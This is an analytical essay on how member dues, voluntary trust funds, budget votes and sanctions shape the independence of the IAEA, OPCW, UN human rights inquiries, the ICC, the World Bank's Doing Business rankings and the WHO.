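The penalty, like the UN's, does little to discourage late payment. A government can pay every bill a year late and keep its vote indefinitely, in effect borrowing a year's dues from the agency without interest.

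The pressure is more awkward because Grossi is a candidate for UN secretary-general, and the United States can veto his appointment. In August he told an audience in Washington that he did not find it "illogical" for the United States to withhold money from a UN whose direction it disliked, according to TASS's *UN needs to rebuild trust with major donors*. He added that dues are an obligation and that members should pay them. He was talking about the UN, not the IAEA, and many diplomats would privately agree with him, but it is still uncomfortable that the head of an inspectorate waiting for American dues needs American support for his next job.

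### Exempting the largest payers

The five states that the Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises as nuclear powers (the United States, Russia, China, France and Britain) pay about half of the IAEA's regular budget. The treaty obliges only its other members to place all their nuclear material under safeguards. Each of the five has instead voluntarily offered some civilian facilities for inspection, leaving out anything military, and the IAEA inspects only a few of those offered. It has little reason to spend more on them, since inspections are meant to detect countries secretly acquiring nuclear weapons and these five openly have them.

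Inspectors will not report on American or Chinese warheads, so the United States and China have no reason to threaten the budget over such a report. This removes the most obvious conflict of interest. The two countries' dues mostly pay for information about other countries, and they usually want that work done well.

However, funders still care what inspectors conclude about their allies and enemies, as the American position on Iran showed. Exempting the nuclear powers keeps the agency out of trouble with them, but it leaves the arsenals that could do the most damage unchecked, and it would be odd to call that independence. If an inspectorate's main funders were also the main source of the danger, exempting them would defeat most of its purpose.

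Japan and Germany offer a better test of whether a body can inspect its own funders. They are the third- and fourth-largest contributors on the UN's scale, have no nuclear weapons and accept full safeguards. Japan's plutonium stocks make it one of the countries the IAEA watches most closely. The agency's 2025 budget set aside €1.4 million to develop safeguards for J-MOX, a Japanese plant that will make reactor fuel containing plutonium. Neither country is known for using its dues to soften inspections.

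A likely reason is that both want inspectors to confirm their compliance. A clean report reassures Japan's neighbours and suppliers that its plutonium is for electricity, but only if they believe Tokyo hasn't paid for the result. Letting the inspected party fund its inspectors seems much less dangerous if that party gains from being believed. WADA's members have some of the same interest, since a medal is worth less if everyone suspects the winner. Iran, at the other extreme, pays dues far too small to give it any leverage over the agency, but it can refuse to let the inspectors in.

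### Votes over naming the users of chemical weapons

The OPCW has had a more open fight over its budget. At first, its inspectors could establish whether someone had used a chemical weapon in Syria, but not who used it. A separate team run jointly with the UN named culprits, including the Syrian government, until Russia vetoed its renewal in the Security Council in November 2017.

Britain and its allies then took the question to the OPCW, where no country has a veto. In June 2018 a special conference of the members voted by 82 to 24 to let the organisation identify the users of chemical weapons in Syria. Russia, Iran and Syria were among those that voted against. The organisation set up an Investigation and Identification Team to do this.

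Opponents of attribution continued the dispute through the budget. Members had normally adopted budgets by consensus, but that November they had to vote on the 2019 budget, which included money for attribution. It passed by 99 to 27. A year later the next budget passed by 106 to 19. Russia, China and Iran voted against, arguing that attribution went beyond the Chemical Weapons Convention and belonged to the Security Council. Supporters answered that the convention requires the organisation to ensure compliance, and that this is hard to do if no one may identify violators.

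A budget needs two thirds of the votes cast for and against. In 2018, opponents cast 27 of the 126 votes, 16 fewer than they needed to block it. A year later they had less support. ISHR accuses China and Russia of using the same tactic against the UN's human rights work, but the tactic fails against a large and determined majority. In its first report, issued in April 2020, the team blamed the Syrian air force for three attacks on the town of Ltamenah. In later reports it also blamed Syrian government forces for other attacks, most prominently the one on Douma in 2018.

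Voluntary trust funds helped to pay for the OPCW's missions in Syria, including its work to identify who had used chemical weapons. The OPCW keeps these funds separate from its budget and may spend each one only on a stated purpose. Western governments and the European Union were prominent donors. They had also led the campaign for the OPCW to identify those responsible, and were among the Syrian government's main critics.

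### The American funding limits of 2026

In October 2026, Stricker wrote in *Washington Reportedly Limits Funding to Key WMD Verification Agencies* that American funding limits had affected two leading nonproliferation agencies. One was certainly the OPCW. The other was probably the IAEA, an inference from its warnings about unpaid dues that year. It is not established how much the United States was holding back from the IAEA.

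Greg Koblentz, an American weapons expert, told Reuters that by October the United States had paid the OPCW only 20 per cent of its €17 million contribution for 2026, according to The Times of Israel's *Missing US payments leave chemical weapons watchdog facing budget crisis, may pause Syria work*. That leaves €13.6 million unpaid. *США выплатили 20% от положенных взносов в ОЗХО, пишет WP* (2026), from the Russian agency ПРАЙМ, also reports that the United States had paid a fifth, but puts its dues at about $90 million, roughly the OPCW's whole budget.

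On 23 November the OPCW's new director-general, Sabrina Dallafior, told members that a quarter of the annual budget of €83 million was missing (Deutsch 2026, *US arrears leave chemical weapons watchdog facing budget crisis*). If the American debt had not changed since October, it made up about two thirds of the gap of about €20.8 million, and other members owed the remaining €7 million or so.

| | Million euros |
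|---|---|
| Annual budget | 83 |
| American dues for 2026 | 17 |
| American dues unpaid in October | 13.6 |
| Total missing in November | about 20.8 |
| Reserve, now exhausted | 8 |

An €8 million reserve covers a missing quarter of the budget for less than five months, if income and spending are spread evenly over the year. Dallafior said the organisation had already used up the reserve. She told staff that it would pause operations in December and revise its plans for 2027. The Egyptian news site Elbalad News reports in *منظمة حظر الأسلحة الكيميائية قد تعلق أنشطتها في يناير 2027.. اعرف السبب* that she also warned the organisation might suspend activities from 1 January, with travel, logistics, security and equipment at risk. The organisation's financial advisers had warned in July that it might have to cancel or postpone inspections around the world, which they called unprecedented.

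According to ПРАЙМ, the State Department explained the US position to the Washington Post by saying that it continually assesses whether the OPCW can manage taxpayers' money responsibly, and that it supports the mission but wants the budget to achieve as much as possible. After Dallafior's speech, the department declined to discuss specific contributions and again stressed efficiency, Head Topics' *OPCW事務局長が財政危機を表明 米国拠出金未納が主因* reports.

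A payer can reasonably ask about efficiency, but the argument is weak here. The Jerusalem Post's *Donald Trump should fund OPCW amid Iran chemical weapons threat*, an opinion piece by Stricker and Koblentz, points out that the United States voted for the budget it is not paying. The United States has not said publicly which spending it objects to or what the OPCW would have to change to get the money, so the OPCW has no public demand to give in to. The non-payment looks more like part of Trump's general policy towards international bodies than an attempt to change the OPCW's findings, though a private demand is possible.

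The timing is bad for eliminating Syria's chemical weapons, an aim Washington says it supports. Bashar al-Assad, whose forces had used chemical weapons, fell from power in December 2024, and the new Syrian government has let the inspectors in. In May 2026 they confirmed the discovery of dozens of munitions that Assad had hidden from them. By August the OPCW had verified the destruction of 42 aerial bombs, the first such destruction in Syria since 2014. Syria has also handed over more than 100,000 documents, according to *Chemical Security Is National Security* (Koblentz, 2026). Nineteen questions about what Assad failed to declare are still open.

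Powerful opponents of attribution voted against the budget twice and lost both times. The United States had supported attribution and voted for the 2026 budget, but its failure to pay did far more to halt the inspectors than those votes did. China's share on the UN's scale of assessments is almost as large as the American one, so it could do similar damage by withholding payment over a finding it disliked, without winning a vote.

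### Do trust funds let donors set the priorities?

Critics of the trust funds say that they let rich governments choose which crimes the OPCW investigates. The Syrian case lends this criticism some support, because Assad's adversaries were paying for inquiries into him and he could tell his allies that those adversaries had bought the result. Donors also tend to pay for what already interests them. Stricker and Koblentz say that new allegations from Sudan could require further investigations, but the recent gifts are for other purposes, such as Syria and training.

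Defenders of these gifts reply that without them the work would be done later and with fewer people, or not at all. This is fairly convincing for Syria. More than three quarters of the members voting approved the task in 2018, and the annual budgets that followed passed by similar or larger majorities. Because the members chose the task, the case is very different from Norland paying for inspections of a rival's dams. But the members approve more tasks than they pay for, and the donors then decide which of those tasks go ahead. The OPCW could reduce this problem by asking for gifts to a common fund for all investigations and letting its own staff choose among them. Donors might well give less to such a fund, so the OPCW would have to decide how much money it would give up for the freedom to choose.

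The 2026 crisis has shown a more practical limit to voluntary funding. In November Germany gave €1.4 million and Spain €350,000, but both gifts went to trust funds, Elbalad News reports, so they could not pay general running costs. Unrestricted, they would still have covered only about 8 per cent of the gap. Dallafior's pause for December covers activities that voluntary money partly funds, including the deployments to Syria. A donor can pay for an inspector's flight to Damascus, but the mission still needs staff, laboratories and security officers, which the organisation pays for out of its dues.

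## United Nations inquiries and the International Criminal Court

Opponents of naming the users of chemical weapons lost two budget votes at the OPCW, and its investigators got their money. States that object to the United Nations' human rights inquiries have also lost every budget vote on them, but the inquiries still end up with fewer investigators than planned. Most of this shortfall arises before the vote, when a small committee decides how many posts to recommend, or after it, when the money doesn't arrive.

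### How an inquiry gets its posts

The 47-state Human Rights Council in Geneva creates an inquiry by passing a resolution, but it has no money of its own. UN budget officials send a cost estimate to the Advisory Committee on Administrative and Budgetary Questions, whose 21 members are supposed to act as independent experts. The committee recommends how many posts to fund. All 193 UN members then negotiate the budget in the General Assembly's Fifth Committee between October and December, and the full Assembly adopts it. The UN human rights office (OHCHR) hires the staff.

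The Council holds two of its three yearly sessions after the Secretary-General has proposed the next budget. Many inquiries therefore reach New York as late additions to that budget, which opponents can target by resolution number.

*Budget Battles at the UN* (Datt, 2025) describes UN budget negotiations, using 37 interviews and unpublished negotiating drafts from 2019 to 2024. Datt wrote it for the International Service for Human Rights (ISHR), which campaigns for more human rights funding. The interviewees are anonymous, Russia declined to meet ISHR, and China did not reply. But anyone can check the votes and budgets in UN records.

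### Weakening an inquiry after losing the vote on its mandate

When the Council creates an inquiry over the objections of the government concerned, that government and its allies can start by asking questions. OHCHR has recently had to submit 40 to 50 pages of written answers to the Fifth Committee in a year, and the advisory committee has also asked it hundreds of questions.

The advisory committee can then recommend fewer posts. In the budgets for 2021 to 2025, OHCHR asked for 312 new posts and the committee opposed 124 of them. Most of the committee's members are former budget diplomats. In August 2025, six of the 21 also worked for their countries' missions to the UN, and one Indian diplomat sat on both committees. Several delegates told Datt that in 2022 the chair adopted a minority view, pushed by China and Russia, against a new way of funding Council mandates.

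The advisory committee's recommendation stands unless the Fifth Committee explicitly decides otherwise, so a deadlock helps whoever prefers the lower number. Suppose officials request 25 posts for an inquiry and the advisory committee recommends 13. If the inquiry's supporters ask for all 25, the government under investigation demands zero, and the two sides can't agree, the inquiry gets 13. In 2021 China and Russia proposed cutting all funding for 17 Council resolutions. Their proposal failed, but so did almost every attempt to undo the advisory committee's cuts. In five years the Fifth Committee reversed only two of the advisory committee's recommendations on OHCHR staff.

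China and Russia also proposed paying for the same 17 resolutions from voluntary contributions. The inquiries would then have depended largely on Western donors and been open to the same criticism as the OPCW's trust funds.

Supporters of the inquiries can outvote their opponents, and did so in 2022 by 84 to 19, securing $51.6 million for 57 Council resolutions and decisions. They seldom force a vote, probably in part because the large Western payers value consensus, which protects them from being outvoted on money. The Fifth Committee has sought consensus since 1986, after the US passed a law that would cut its share of the budget from 25 to 20 per cent unless large payers got more say. Donor leverage therefore helped create the consensus practice that opponents of inquiries now exploit.

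States that fail in the negotiations can still propose removing the funding altogether. Datt counts 20 attempts to defund human rights work by vote between 2004 and 2024. Israel made seven of them, more than any other state, all against mandates on the occupied Palestinian territory. ISHR's *UN80 Reform* describes another vote in December 2025.

| Year | Proposed by | Target | For defunding | Against | Abstained |
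|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | African Group | Expert on sexual orientation and gender identity | 65 | 82 | 16 |
| 2021 | Israel | Inquiry on the occupied Palestinian territory | 8 | 125 | 34 |
| 2022 | Ethiopia | Inquiry on Ethiopia | 32 | 71 | 50 |
| 2023 | Sudan | Inquiry on Sudan | 34 | 72 | 38 |
| 2024 | Russia, China and allies | Nine Council resolutions | 15 | 79 | 52 |
| 2025 | Russia, China and allies | 18 Council resolutions | 14 | 85 | 48 |

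Ethiopia's motion would have passed if 40 of the 50 abstaining states had voted for it, but the 2025 motion would have failed even if every abstaining state had supported it.

ISHR complains that states support inquiries in Geneva and then fail to defend them in New York. In 2024 nine Council members abstained on the joint motion after voting for at least one of the resolutions it targeted. The complaint is only partly fair, because the motion combined nine resolutions, and a state that supported one and opposed the others had a reason to abstain.

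### Does the budget process single out human rights?

Human Rights Watch's *UN Member Countries Should Resist Defunding Human Rights* (2023) argues that the Fifth Committee should fund mandates and let other bodies decide which ones should exist. The 47 members of the Human Rights Council in Geneva are committing money that all 193 UN member states owe, so it is understandable for the other 146 to want a say. But they already have one, and the majority has chosen to pay whenever the question has gone to a vote. It is harder to defend using closed negotiations to block funding that the majority supports.

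The advisory committee recommended cuts of between 1 and 4 per cent to the human rights section of each budget from 2021 to 2025, and of less than 0.6 per cent to development. Datt treats this as evidence of bias, but it could also reflect a general dislike of new posts, which would lead the committee to cut most where officials requested the most posts. The human rights section grew from about $130 million to about $258 million over the same period, while development grew far more slowly. Because bias and thrift would produce similar figures, accounts of members taking instructions from their governments matter more as evidence, but these accounts come from anonymous diplomats.

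In autumn 2025 the Council agreed by consensus to set up a body to investigate atrocities in Afghanistan. The Secretary-General requested 25 new posts and $14.6 million for 2026 to carry out this and the other Council resolutions of 2025 that his original budget had not anticipated. The advisory committee cut the money by a fifth and the posts to 13, and the Fifth Committee accepted the cuts. The Afghan inquiry got ten of the posts and the other resolutions shared three, so the request for Afghanistan must have been for between 10 and 22 posts. By comparison, the advisory committee had supported 24 of the 30 posts requested for a 2023 resolution on economic and social rights that China had helped to lead, and China tried to get the other six restored.

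### Approved posts without cash

OHCHR received only 87 per cent of its approved regular budget in 2024, a shortfall of about $26 million. China paid its contribution in late September in 2022, in mid-November in 2023 and on 27 December in 2024. A payment in late December comes too late to fund an investigator whom the UN could not afford to hire in June. The UN left $255 million of its 2024 budget unspent, mainly because payments came late. Under a rule that the Assembly scrapped in 2026, the UN owed its members credits for unspent money, so a state could pay late, prevent the UN from spending the money and then get some of it back. China's share of the credits, at its 2024 rate of 15.3 per cent, would have been about $39 million.

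China's mission told the Financial Times that its delays were procedural and could not be compared with the largest contributor's long-term failure to pay. It has a point about the amounts, since members owed $1.586 billion in December 2025, according to ISHR, and the United States owed 95 per cent of that. But a person Datt interviewed in 2024 said that American payments, though late, had been predictable, while the UN did not know when China's would come.

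The shortage hit inquiries especially hard because they depend heavily on temporary staff and travel. By mid-2025 OHCHR had received 85 per cent of what it needed for core staff salaries, 73 per cent for temporary staff and 45 per cent for operations and activities. A new commission of inquiry on the Democratic Republic of the Congo could not start work, and at the end of the year it and the inquiry on Palestine were still not fully operational. The deputy head of the UN's investigation into crimes in Myanmar told AFP that it could lose 27 positions, a third of its staff, under proposed cuts (*UN rights work facing 'existential threat' amid targeted cuts*).

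A temporary lack of cash can also lead to permanent cuts. The 2026 budget abolished 117 OHCHR posts. Nearly all were vacant because the UN had stopped hiring to save cash when payments came late, and vacant posts were the easiest to abolish. In 2019 the Group of 77 and China, a bloc of developing countries, proposed abolishing any OHCHR post that had been vacant for more than two years.

Nothing suggests that Washington or Beijing delayed its dues to stop the Congo inquiry. Withholding dues is a poor way to stop a particular inquiry because it reduces funding for the whole UN budget. When the United States withheld $10.6 million over the Human Rights Council, the Secretariat did not have to take that sum from the Council. China can target particular mandates in budget negotiations, and its late payments then make it harder to carry out the mandates that remain.

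### Article 19 and the September payment

In May 2026 the UN said the United States owed it more than $4 billion, including $2.04 billion for the regular budget and $2.2 billion for peacekeeping. Washington said it owed much less. On 21 August Reuters reported that the State Department had told Congress it planned to pay $725 million towards the regular budget (*US plans $725 million payment towards its large UN debt*). The UN received the money on 15 September, a few days after a separate $102 million for peacekeeping. The United States still owed $1.312 billion to the regular budget, but a UN spokesman said it was no longer in danger of losing its vote in 2027 (Reuters, *US pays $725 million to UN, easing its debt dispute with the world body*).

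Under Article 19, a state loses its vote once its arrears reach its dues for the previous two full years, counting both regular and peacekeeping dues. A year's bill does not count as arrears until the year is over. The Assembly may make an exception for a state that cannot pay for reasons beyond its control. In autumn 2025, four countries had arrears this large, but one of them, São Tomé and Príncipe, could still vote under such an exception.

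Article 19 lets a member keep its vote indefinitely while owing just under two years' dues. If Norland, the imaginary member that owes $10 million a year, pays nothing for two years, it owes $20 million and loses its vote. If it pays $1 million before the second year ends, it owes $19 million and keeps its vote. After that, it must pay about $10 million a year, its normal dues, to keep its vote, but it never has to repay the $19 million. A state with a 22 per cent share can therefore permanently withhold almost 44 per cent of a year's budget without losing its vote.

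The American payments fit this pattern. Eugene Chen, a former UN official, had told Reuters in August that the United States would probably lose its vote in January without further payments. But Washington gave no reason for paying, and an American official said payments depended on continued reforms, so it may have had more than one motive. The penalty would also have been mild, since Article 19 does not affect a permanent member's veto in the Security Council.

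### Who pays for the International Criminal Court

The International Criminal Court in The Hague tries individuals for genocide, war crimes, crimes against humanity and aggression. It is independent of the UN, and its roughly 125 member states fund it on an adapted version of the UN scale. The United States, China and Russia have not joined, so they have no dues to withhold, and members pay larger shares than they do at the UN. Japan pays the most, at roughly twice its UN percentage, followed by Germany, Britain and France. The Court has its own rule that members can lose their vote if their arrears reach two years of contributions.

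From about 2011, several of the largest payers, including Japan, Germany, France, Britain and Italy, pressed for budgets that did not rise even with inflation. The Court's budget grew only from about €145 million in 2017 to about €148 million in 2021, while prosecutors opened investigations in Afghanistan, the Philippines, Palestine and elsewhere. A British representative made a serious argument for restraint in 2018, complaining that the Court had spent €1.5 billion in 20 years and secured three convictions for its core crimes. But Britain was also a possible target, because prosecutors were then examining whether British soldiers had committed war crimes in Iraq.

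The prosecutor, Fatou Bensouda, closed that examination in December 2020. She had found reason to believe that British forces had committed war crimes, but the Court may step in only when a state fails to investigate genuinely, and she could not conclude that Britain was unwilling to do so. Her published reasons are legal, and no one has shown that Britain's dues influenced her decision.

The Security Council has increased the Court's costs without providing money to cover them. The Court can normally investigate only crimes connected to a member state, but the Council can refer crimes committed anywhere, as it did for Darfur in 2005 and Libya in 2011. The Court's treaty allows the UN to pay for such cases if the General Assembly approves, but the Council specified in both resolutions that the UN would bear none of the expense. The Court's members have since paid tens of millions of euros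 for the two investigations. When their governments also hold the budget flat, the Court has to take investigators for Darfur from other cases. Non-members on the Security Council can therefore help set the Court's workload without contributing any money.

### Did money decide which cases the Court pursued?

In December 2020 Bensouda announced that both Ukraine and Nigeria met the legal conditions for a full investigation. She also warned that her office lacked the resources for its workload, and she did not ask the judges to authorise either investigation. After Russia's full-scale invasion in February 2022, more than 40 member states referred Ukraine to the Court, and her successor, Karim Khan, opened an investigation within days. He asked governments for money and staff. Britain promised £1 million, and the European Union later provided €7.25 million, equal to nearly 5 per cent of the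 Court's annual budget. By May, 21 states had offered to lend him experts, and he sent 42 people to Ukraine, his office's largest field deployment until then. The office had still not opened an investigation into Nigeria by the end of 2025.

The contrast gives some support to critics who say that rich governments bought priority for a war they cared about, but the cases also differed legally. The prosecutor does not need the judges' permission to open an investigation when a state has referred the case, and no state had referred Nigeria. Afghanistan is a stronger example for the critics. In September 2021 Khan put aside alleged crimes by American forces and the former Afghan government's forces to concentrate on the Taliban and Islamic State, partly because of limited resources. The shortage of money gave him a reason to drop the suspects whom the United States most wanted left alone, although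 his office also said that the crimes of the Taliban and Islamic State were graver and ongoing.

Khan told critics that the new money went into a common fund for all investigations and that he could assign the borrowed experts to any of them. Donors still have some influence under this arrangement, because those who give during one war but not others determine when the Court can expand, and borrowed investigators return to careers in their own governments.

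The best evidence of the Court's independence from its funders came in November 2024, when its judges issued arrest warrants for the Israeli prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, and his former defence minister, even though Germany, the Court's second-largest funder, had argued that Israel should have a proper chance to investigate the allegations itself. On this record, money has strongly affected how quickly the Court starts investigations and how many people it can send, but there is little sign that members' dues decide whom it charges.

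### Sanctions are a different weapon

The United States owes the Court no dues, but it has used sanctions to put pressure on it. In February 2025 Trump issued an order allowing sanctions on Court officials, and by December his government had sanctioned eight judges and three senior prosecutors, mainly over the cases concerning Israel and Afghanistan. The sanctions freeze any assets these officials have in the United States, generally bar them from entering the country and forbid Americans to do business with them. Foreign banks often refuse sanctioned customers too, because the banks need access to dollars.

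The sanctions on Court officials target individuals for particular decisions, whereas withheld dues hurt everyone who works for an organisation. A reserve or an extra contribution from Japan would not help a judge whose credit card has stopped working. The Court needs other suppliers, and governments willing to protect those suppliers. In early 2025 it paid its staff three months in advance in case its banks cut it off, and later that year it decided to replace its Microsoft software with a European alternative.

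## The World Bank and the World Health Organization as judges of their own funders

In 2017, World Bank staff raised China's place in a published ranking while the Bank's managers were seeking support from China, one of its owners, for an increase in the Bank's capital. Emails from the time survive as evidence. Critics accuse the World Health Organization (WHO), the UN's health agency, of favouring China in a similar way at the start of the COVID-19 pandemic, but the evidence that money played a part there is much thinner. No one has shown that the International Criminal Court changed a decision for the sake of a government that funds it.

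### How China kept its place in the rankings

The World Bank lends to developing countries and belongs to its member governments, whose votes depend mainly on how much capital they have put in. From 2003 to 2019 it also published *Doing Business*, a yearly report that scored how easily a small or medium-sized firm could do things such as start up, borrow and pay taxes under each country's rules. By 2017 the report ranked 190 economies, and governments competed to move up.

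In *Investigation of Data Irregularities in Doing Business 2018 and Doing Business 2020*, Machen, Jones and colleagues (2021) reconstructed what happened to China's score. They are lawyers at WilmerHale, a firm the Bank hired in January 2021. They collected about five million documents, reviewed the 80,000 that looked most relevant and interviewed more than three dozen current and former employees.

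From mid-2017 to April 2018, the Bank was asking its members for new capital. Its managers feared that one important shareholder would reduce its commitment, and China was uneasy about how the Bank would recalculate members' shareholdings. Kristalina Georgieva, then the Bank's chief executive and second to its president, Jim Yong Kim, told the investigators that the Bank would have been in "very deep trouble" if the campaign had missed its goals. In April 2018 the members endorsed a $13 billion capital increase, which was to raise China's voting share in the Bank's main lending arm from about 4.5 to 5.7 per cent.

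China had come 78th in the 2017 edition, and from May of that year its officials complained to Kim and others that the ranking ignored their reforms. In October the draft of the 2018 edition put China 85th. China's score had improved, but the scores of the countries ranked near it had improved more. On 16 October a leader of the *Doing Business* team approved the report for printing with China at 85. Over the next three days, Kim's aides and then Georgieva discussed ways of raising China's rank.

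| Idea | Result |
|---|---|
| Add Hong Kong's data to China's | China would have risen to 70th; Georgieva ruled it out for political reasons |
| Add Macao's data as well | The team had none |
| Use the better score of Beijing and Shanghai instead of an average | Rejected, because other countries would have risen too |
| Change three data points for China alone | China rose to 78th; the Bank published this version |

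The three data points concerned starting a business, paying taxes and the legal rights of lenders and borrowers. A small group of team leaders looked for figures they could plausibly question and could change with the "least damage" to the rest of the report. For example, they increased the partial credit they had originally given China for a law on loans backed by collateral. Together the changes added almost one point to China's score. The report came out on 31 October with China at 78th, the same rank as the year before.

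Experts disagreed about the effect of the Chinese law, so a reviewer who looked only at that entry might have accepted the higher mark. Raising the mark was improper because managers had first decided which country needed a better result, and their staff then searched that country's data for doubtful points to resolve in its favour. Outsiders could hardly have detected this from the published report.

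### The role of China's money

The record does not show any Chinese official threatening to withhold support for the capital increase. WilmerHale warns readers not to infer any misconduct by Chinese officials, since many governments lobbied over their rankings. China's representative on the Bank's board did say that everyone would be "relieved" if the ranking improved and that China would not be pleased if it fell. The case resembles that of the director who leaves Norland's largest dam off the inspection calendar without being asked, except that the Bank's managers left written evidence.

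The evidence that staff changed the data is stronger than the evidence about why they did it. The official who oversaw the team told WilmerHale that Georgieva thanked him for doing his "bit for multilateralism". He took this to mean that he had helped to avoid angering China during the capital negotiations. The timing supports his interpretation, but it is still only one person's interpretation of a remark. The managers may also have wanted to avoid conflict with a country that was an important client as well as a shareholder.

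The affair also supports the earlier inference that short contracts make officials timid. Several team members on short contracts feared that the Bank would not renew their contracts, which would have forced some of them to leave the United States. But they were afraid of their managers, as permanent staff were too, and probably gave little thought to China's contribution to the Bank's capital.

WilmerHale found a second case in the 2020 edition. Saudi Arabia had complained about its previous results and had signed several contracts for paid advice from the Bank, some of it on matters that *Doing Business* measured. A draft list of the most improved countries put Jordan first and Saudi Arabia second. Simeon Djankov, a founder of the report and by then a director at the Bank, told the team to find a way to move Jordan down. An employee went to Jordan to check its reforms and found the data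 correct. The team instead raised Saudi Arabia by giving it an extra point for legal rights and shortening the time firms supposedly needed to comply with its new value-added tax.

Machen and colleagues conclude that the changes to Saudi Arabia's data were probably a reward for the country's importance to the Bank, including its advisory contracts. They also list other possible motives. Djankov had predicted in a speech in Riyadh that Saudi Arabia would do well, and he was talking with Saudi officials about reviving a club for reforming countries. He also had the team withhold credit for three reforms in Azerbaijan because he distrusted its government, so data at the Bank could be changed without benefiting any payer.

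Most of the employees interviewed objected to the advisory contracts themselves. The Bank was selling governments advice on how to improve and then grading the improvement, so a poor grade reflected badly on its own advice. Senior managers had also arranged advisory projects for China after its disappointing result in the 2018 edition.

### What those named replied

Georgieva was managing director of the International Monetary Fund (IMF) by the time WilmerHale reported. In a statement published by the IMF (2021), she said she disagreed "fundamentally" with the findings about her role. She denied asking Djankov to get involved. Shanta Devarajan, the economist who oversaw the team in 2017, later said publicly that Georgieva had never pressed him to change the numbers and had only asked him to verify them. Kim said his aides might have taken his wish for information about China's ranking as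 an instruction to improve it, though he thought it unlikely that they had acted on their own. WilmerHale found no proof that he ordered improper changes.

Djankov said he had no role in revising the 2018 edition and had been in London for most of the period, but according to the Bank's door records, he was in Washington. He also could not remember replying "Excellent work" to the email that listed the three changes, or telling the team to publish. Georgieva's denial is harder to dismiss, because the case against her rests more on colleagues' memories. The emails show that she followed the matter closely and wanted it settled, and she collected a printed copy from a manager's home a few days before publication. However, no one has produced a written order from her to alter a figure.

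The IMF's board held several meetings in October 2021 on the allegations against Kristalina Georgieva. It decided that the evidence "did not conclusively demonstrate" that she had played an improper role and declared full confidence in her, according to *IMF backs Kristalina Georgieva after report she had ranking data manipulated* (Kurtenbach, 2021). BusinessLIVE's *IMF board backs Kristalina Georgieva but US is still wary* (2021) reports that European governments had wanted to end the affair before that week's annual meetings. The American treasury secretary, Janet Yellen, told Georgieva that the investigation raised serious issues, but saw no basis for removing her without more direct evidence.

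The board was judging one person's conduct, so its decision does not support China's published score. The Bank's review in December 2020 had already confirmed all three changes. China and the Bank's other large shareholders have seats on the IMF's board, so governments with an interest in the case again helped to decide it.

### The end of the rankings and the safeguards in B-READY

The Bank had paused *Doing Business* in August 2020, when it first disclosed irregularities in the data. It abolished the report on 16 September 2021, the day it released WilmerHale's findings, saying that trust in its research was "vital" and announcing a new approach to the subject (World Bank, 2021). A panel of outside economists, whose review the Bank released four days later, advised it not to both score countries and charge them for advice on improving their scores.

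The successor, Business Ready or B-READY, first appeared in October 2024 and covered 50 economies. It gives countries separate scores for their regulations, the public services that support firms and how smoothly firms can operate in practice. It does not combine these scores into one ranking, so governments cannot press for a particular overall rank. Part of the data comes from surveys of firms, which leaves less to the judgement of staff in Washington. Written rules specify who may approve data, and the Bank publishes the detailed answers and the scoring method so that outsiders can recalculate the results.

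This would make some of the earlier manipulation harder, such as changing the method for one country. It would help less with cases like the entry on China's collateral law, where staff revised a defensible judgement before publication, because an outsider who recalculated China's score from the revised entry would get the same result as the Bank. An independent reviewer would need to see the earlier drafts and the reasons for each change. WilmerHale recommended regular audits from outside the team for this purpose. It also suggested that the Bank reconsider its use of short-term contracts and keep rankings within the team until they were final. None of these safeguards changes who owns the Bank, which still sells advice to the governments it scores.

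### How the WHO came to depend on earmarked money

Governments and foundations pay for most of the WHO's work through voluntary contributions. Dues cover less than 20 per cent of its budget, according to the WHO. Donors tightly restricted 87 per cent of the voluntary money it received in 2022 and 2023 to particular programmes and periods, and tied another 6 per cent loosely to a theme. The WHO could spend only 6.6 per cent as it chose. Devex's *Who's funding the World Health Organization?* shows that the earmarked share of all income reached 86.8 per cent in 2020, the highest in the decade it covers, so the agency had very little unrestricted money in the first year of the pandemic.

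The United States was the WHO's largest donor in 2022 and 2023, at $1.284 billion, followed by Germany and the Gates Foundation. These three had also been the biggest sources of earmarked money a few years earlier, according to the Center for Global Development. They paid mostly for particular health programmes, and the Gates Foundation's money went largely to eradicating polio. Earmarked gifts can distort what the WHO works on, but they don't obviously give a donor a say over how the WHO judges an outbreak in that donor's territory.

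The WHO's members agreed in 2022 to raise dues until they covered half of the base budget, which excludes emergency appeals and polio. Dues had paid for only 16 per cent of the budget in 2020 and 2021. The members aimed to reach half by 2028–29 if possible and by 2030–31 at the latest. The plan was expected to bring in about $600 million more a year, according to PAHO's *World Health Assembly agrees historic decision to sustainably finance WHO*. Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, the WHO's director-general, has said he wants an organisation that is "no longer a contractor to the biggest donors" (quoted in Free Malaysia Today's *WHO chief says turmoil creates chance for reset*, 2026). He added that he didn't mean independence from the member states.

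The first rise of 20 per cent took effect in 2024. In May 2025 the members approved a second for 2026 and 2027, without objection. Anderson (2025), in *Nations Approve WHO Membership Fee Increase as US Exit Squeezes Budget*, puts dues at 40 per cent of the new base budget, but this looks too high. Health Policy Watch's *China’s 2026 WHO Fee Could Match US Levels Today* expected dues of about $692.9 million for 2026 if the United States paid and $537.4 million if it did not. Doubling these sums for the two-year budget gives much lower shares:

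| | Dues over two years | Base budget | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States pays, original budget | $1.39 billion | $5.3 billion | 26% |
| United States pays, reduced budget | $1.39 billion | $4.2 billion | 33% |
| United States does not pay, reduced budget | $1.07 billion | $4.2 billion | 26% |

The WHO's planners use the figures that exclude American money. By those figures, the reform has made real progress since 2020, but dues would still have to almost double to cover half of even the reduced budget. Some of the progress comes from budget cuts, which raise the share covered by dues without giving the WHO more money it can spend freely.

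### The loss of American money

On his first day back in office in January 2025, Trump gave notice that the United States would leave the WHO. On 22 January 2026 the country announced that it had left, blaming the agency's handling of COVID-19. It had been supplying around 18 per cent of the WHO's funds, according to Prothom Alo's *US withdraws from the World Health Organization*.

Devex's *WHO secures 60% of base budget for the next two years* reports that the second rise in dues brings in roughly $180 million over two years. This is less than the $260.6 million in dues that the United States failed to pay for 2024 and 2025. The United States had also promised $490.3 million in voluntary money for those years. *Member States to Discuss US Withdrawal from WHO* (Cullinan, 2026) reports that the WHO did not comment when asked what had become of that promise.

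The WHO cut its planned base budget by about a fifth and halved its senior management. By early 2026 it had abolished 1,241 posts, and another 1,162 people had left or were about to leave. In January it still lacked $1.05 billion for the two years ahead. Losing dues is especially damaging because the WHO's remaining income is mostly earmarked. Even before the American exit took effect, Tedros reported in the WHO's *Financing and implementation of the Programme budget 2024–2025* (2025) that slower payment of dues had made the agency rely more on highly earmarked money.

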